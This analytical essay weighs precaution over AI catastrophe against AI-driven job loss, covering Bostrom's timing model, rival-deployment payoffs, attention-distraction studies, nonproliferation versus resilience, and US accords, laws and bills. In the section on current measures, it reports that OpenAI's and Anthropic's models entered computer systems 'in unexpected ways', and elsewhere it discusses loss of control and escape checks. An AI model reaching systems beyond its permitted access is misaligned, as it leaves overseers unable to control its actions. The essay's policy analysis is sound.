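The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a version for irreversible harm that resembles option value, in which society pays a premium to keep its choices open while it learns more. Stronger versions would stop an activity until its supporters showed it was safe.

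The best objection is that inaction can do irreversible harm too. A new medicine might kill some patients, but patients can also die while regulators delay a good one. A rule against any risk of irreversible harm would therefore forbid both approval and delay. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, presses this objection further than most. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with successful AI they would have 1,400, because they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching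 now and never launching, people gain life on average as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%:

1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 0.97

That number comes mostly from the assumption of 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also considers waiting for safer AI, and finds that the best delay is often short but can be several years when the initial risk is high. In many cases he would develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

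His timing model assumes that everyone faces the same chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. That chance must be 2.5% for people to have 40 years left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. When the risk from AI is fairly small, a year's delay breaks even if it reduces that risk by roughly the share of people who would die while waiting. At the actual death rate, a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points would be enough, but his assumption requires about 2.5. The simplification makes delay look more harmful than it is.

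Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He can therefore treat extinction as a very large number of early deaths and weigh it against the deaths that would occur during a delay. Counting future generations as well would justify much longer delays, because extinction would prevent every life that would have followed, while a delay would lose only some lives. He leaves that perspective for later work.

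The objection refutes any rule that counts only one kind of irreversible harm, but not option value, which already includes the losses from waiting. In the worked example, if a one-period delay also caused deaths valued at more than 5 units, deploying now would be the better choice. Supporters of delay have to count those deaths, but their opponents have to show that AI would have prevented them.

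### What if rivals go ahead?

Waiting protects people only if others wait as well. Suppose that two countries face the choice in the worked example, and that any lasting harm would cost each of them 300 units no matter which one caused it. If one deploys, the other gains nothing in safety by holding back:

Wait while the rival deploys: 9.5 − 15 = −5.5

Deploy when the rival does: 4.5

Both wait: 9.5

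A country that expects its rival to deploy should deploy too. But if each is confident that the other will wait, neither has a reason to deploy first, because deploying alone is worth only 4.5. These payoffs are a reason for an agreement that both countries can verify.

The agreement is more fragile if the two governments disagree about the danger. A government that put the chance of harm at 1% would value deployment at 16.9 and waiting at 9.9, so it would go ahead whatever its rival did. So although poor understanding of AI is a reason for caution, it also makes it harder for countries to be cautious together. Differing interests also make agreement more fragile. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

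### Can economic damage be irreversible?

Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment among the disasters their model could represent, along with damage to democracy and cyberattacks that disrupt production. They also suggest that language models may be impossible to remove from secondary schools once they are in use there, even if they turn out to harm students' learning.

In the worked example, the case for caution depends on how bad the harm is and how long it lasts, whether or not it is economic. A layoff can permanently damage a 55-year-old's career, while the economy as a whole recovers within a few years. Gradual disempowerment could last for generations. In that case, the threshold for caution would be much lower than for an ordinary recession, although survivors would still have some chance to repair what they had lost.

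Economic harm is also easier to learn about gradually, because employers can automate one department at a time while governments track employment and wages. Irreversibility is therefore usually a reason to adopt AI at work in stages. But if a single failure of a particular system could spread everywhere, irreversibility can be a reason not to build that system until people know more.

A country can keep its economic choices open without delaying AI. If its hospitals used AI doctors, it could still pay to train some human ones. The training would look wasteful every year that the AI worked well, but it would let the country go back to human doctors later.

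## Do efforts against one danger weaken efforts against the other?

Training human doctors as a backup would keep some people in work and make it easier for a country to do without AI. Other measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Even a harmless measure uses time, money and public attention that could have gone elsewhere.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, thinks the competition for attention is already doing damage. He told Mills (*Wharton's Mollick*, 2026) that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that existential risk is "stealing all the attention". He is sure that AI will affect jobs, and he wants policies that encourage employers to use it to help workers more than to replace them. He says that if the panic is all about death, nobody will be able to talk about anything else, including AI's possible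 benefits in schools and health care.

Mollick accepts that both dangers deserve concern, so his complaint is a causal claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

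The participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The headlines about existential threats made people take such threats more seriously, raising the capability rating by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

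| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four apparent findings even if the headlines had no effect.

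The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that supports Mollick, but it just misses statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

These experiments are good evidence about readers, but they don't settle the question about institutions. Someone filling in a survey can rate one danger highly without lowering the rating of another, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee has limited hours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also read only five headlines each, more than two years before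 Jacob Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

Members of Congress kept proposing help for workers after Coxon's post of 8 September 2026, which is rough evidence that the debate about extinction did not stop the debate about jobs. Later that month, the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, gathered endorsements for a fund, paid for by the AI industry, to train and support workers. Another group of senators introduced a bill on unemployment benefits in October. But both proposals are still only bills, while the White House and six companies signed an agreement on AI safety three weeks after the post. Mollick could see this as a sign that safety drew more attention than jobs. A simpler explanation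 is that a president can sign a voluntary agreement quickly, whereas changing unemployment insurance takes an act of Congress.

### Could worry about jobs help prevent a catastrophe?

Some campaigners who fear extinction think talking about it is a poor way to get regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers would campaign on everyday harms and use the public pressure to get rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

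Their data on internet searches also bear on Mollick's complaint. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI in August 2025. At that time, there was little public attention for existential risk to divert. However, the campaigners have an interest in finding messages that work, and people who respond well to a message may still do nothing about it. The response to Coxon's post also shows that warnings of extinction can reach a mass audience, at least briefly.

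The plan could fail even if the messages work, because voters worried about their jobs may be satisfied with better unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to contain a misaligned system. Public concern about one danger helps with the other only if campaigners can turn it into support for a policy that addresses both.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. It argues that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Individuals certainly can, but it is harder to cover both from a limited budget. Even so, the amounts at stake are often small enough that a government could pay for both.

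### Do companies gain from talk of catastrophe?

Some critics go further than Mollick and suggest that companies benefit from the distraction. They say the warnings advertise AI to investors and make the executives who issue them the people governments consult.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says critics who make this charge need separate evidence that investment and the executives' influence grew, that talk of existential risk caused the growth, and that this talk drew attention away from present harms. The second claim is doubtful, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed gave them more reason to worry about extinction. Companies also pay close attention to immediate harms that could damage their brands. Still, according to the paper, executives who oppose regulation and offer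 to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

The heads of the AI companies do talk about jobs. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, although he said it was against his own economic interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI has agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. These statements are evidence against the idea that executives talk about extinction to distract from unemployment. But such statements are easy to make, and neither company answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the taxes and public-ownership schemes before Congress.

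The charge is most useful for testing particular policies. A company that warns of catastrophe and then accepts binding rules is acting as if it believes the warning. If a company instead wants only voluntary commitments, people have more reason to be suspicious, though its warning could still be true.

### When one defence undermines another

Policies can conflict even when there is enough attention and money for all of them. Nonproliferation policies limit who can build, obtain or release powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. They appeal to people who fear losing control of AI, because a government can watch a few developers more easily than hundreds.

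Suppose that every company with a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of losing control of it, independently of the others:

Ten companies: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Two companies: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0%

A licence that only two companies can get would reduce the danger of catastrophe by about four fifths. It would also leave every employer, hospital and government dependent on those two companies, which could charge what they liked and would have great political influence. Such concentrated power is one of the harms that people worried about economic disruption most want to prevent.

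In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation would even improve safety. If many products rely on one model, attackers who find a flaw in it can use it against all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer safety researchers would also have the close access to leading models that their work requires. In the example, each company's chance of failure might not stay at 1%, and each failure might do more damage.

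They also think some centralised safety measures give AI more power. For instance, a chatbot might judge better whether a request was malicious if it could read the user's search history, but it would then hold more private data and make more decisions by itself. This is a good objection to such measures, but it does not apply to licences or export controls.

Open release has the opposite effect. It lets small companies, universities and poorer countries run a powerful model without depending on its developer. But people can copy the model, so the developer cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. The argument from option value therefore favours delaying release. A restriction is easier to undo, at least in principle, although the companies it protects from competition would have strong reason to lobby to keep it.

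Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they sort into four groups of measures.

| Group | Examples | If AI proves far more dangerous than they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger institutions | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
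| Defences for any future | Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, reports of harmful incidents, incentives for defenders to use AI | Still helps |
| Spreading power | Competition and open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one | Might make a superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on both sides can agree on the first three groups of measures. This seems realistic, because someone who expects a takeover and someone who expects only inequality both benefit if a researcher can report a dangerous product without being sued. The dispute is about the fourth group, which they recommend pursuing cautiously for now while being ready to change course. Some of these measures can be reversed, since a government can merge its regulators again, but open releases can't be undone.

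### The case against extraordinary intervention

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features of an extraordinary government intervention: it acts on harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention may have only some of these features, and the more it has, the better the justification Narayanan and Kapoor require.

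To show how much intervention can demand, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly point to nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the basic techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They therefore expect governments to need ever harsher controls, beginning with limits on releases and perhaps extending to the movements of researchers. They ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop. They also fear that government power would expand permanently, because other powerful technologies will follow AI.

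Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that governments have overreacted before. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that a feared technology can prove mostly beneficial, but the next one may not. They acknowledge that people have accepted new government powers in other cases, such as the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

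The best answer to their case is that some harms leave no chance to recover. People can learn from a computer worm, but extinction would leave no one to learn, and after a permanent loss of control people could not use what they had learned.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience includes measures taken before any harm occurs. This reply is strong in biology, because screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker before they had a virus to release. It is weaker for loss of control. Well-protected power grids would limit a moderately capable system, but the only defence against one that could defeat those protections would be not to build or run it. Requiring that would restrict a developer before it had harmed anyone, which is at least one feature of an extraordinary intervention. Whether the restriction is justified depends on how likely such a system is, and the two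 sides disagree about that too.

Narayanan and Kapoor may also underestimate what a few months are worth. Suppose that clinics need 12 months to protect themselves from a new kind of cyberattack, and that open-weight models able to carry it out would arrive after 6. A restriction delays those models by 4 months:

Exposed without the restriction: 12 − 6 = 6 months

Exposed with it: 12 − 10 = 2 months

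The delay shortens the period of danger by two thirds, so nonproliferation and resilience can support each other. But if the clinics do nothing, the delay only postpones the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that restricting access might help in the short run, and they consider testing before release a mild measure that can give defenders time.

Another difficulty is that resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and local organisations to act together, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. They conclude that it should improve, but a critic could reasonably reply that a plan that depends on better government is no more certain to succeed than one that depends on controlling AI companies.

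### What current measures do about catastrophe

The White House agreement is mild by this standard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026 and agreed on dates in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to adopt minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

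The controls deal mainly with misalignment and loss of control. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did earlier in the year. The accord's weakness is enforcement. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could fully keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release its next model before the auditor had reported.

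President Trump had also issued an executive order in June telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A month would help defenders prepare for a model's hacking skills, but it is far too short to redesign a model with bad goals.

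Three states have passed laws regulating AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

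Most of these duties are the kinds of measures that Narayanan and Kapoor hope everyone can accept. They produce evidence and make failures harder to hide, but they don't stop anyone from building a model. The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

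### What current measures do about jobs

Most help for displaced workers has only been proposed. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills from the year to March 2026, which mainly aim to collect better data and support training. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and whether training programmes could grow quickly enough in a sudden downturn.

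Some states have started by collecting data on AI-related layoffs. From 1 January, companies that make mass layoffs in California must tell the state if AI or automation is the reason, though KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* suggests that some won't admit it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) counts three states with such rules and reports that companies cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in 2026 through November, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Requiring companies to give reasons would not make these figures accurate, but it might stop them from blaming AI only when doing so impresses investors.

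Two later bills would respond automatically if unemployment rose, which partly addresses GovAI's concern about speed. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes Senator Ron Wyden's plan to pay benefits for up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5%. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes a House bill that would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The companies would owe 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rates would rise with unemployment.

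The starting rates would not go far in a crisis. If the companies had $100 billion in taxable revenue and a public job cost $50,000 a year:

Tax at 3%: $3 billion

Jobs: $3 billion ÷ $50,000 = 60,000

One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. If AI had put millions out of work, AI revenue would presumably be much higher, but the unemployment rate would probably have to rise steeply too.

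Better unemployment insurance is the least controversial of these ideas because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues that a stronger safety net helps people who lose a job for any reason, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* says that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Better unemployment insurance would help just as much if a cyberattack closed factories for months.

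### The dangers that neither programme covers

Safety rules and help for workers hardly compete at present. Checking whether a model can escape doesn't reduce the help available to an unemployed translator, and longer unemployment benefits don't make a model harder to control. Both efforts are weakest against the worst cases. A voluntary accord gives no one the authority to stop a company from going ahead with a dangerous system, and its signatories cannot make promises for developers in other countries. GovAI says governments still need to plan for a drastic change in the labour market that might leave few jobs to retrain for.

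Efforts against both dangers leave concentrated power unaddressed, because neither safety audits nor unemployment benefits limit what a few companies can do with their influence. Sanders comes closest to addressing it with his proposal for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give Americans shares in those companies. People would then have an income from AI that did not depend on having a job.

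His plan could also create a conflict between the two aims. If millions of families relied on dividends from AI companies, a pause in development would cost them money, and they might vote against it even when safety researchers thought it necessary. A tax on AI revenue would give the government a similar incentive to oppose a pause. A public fund that owned shares across the whole economy would depend less on the speed of AI development, but it would pay out less if the AI companies captured most of the gains.
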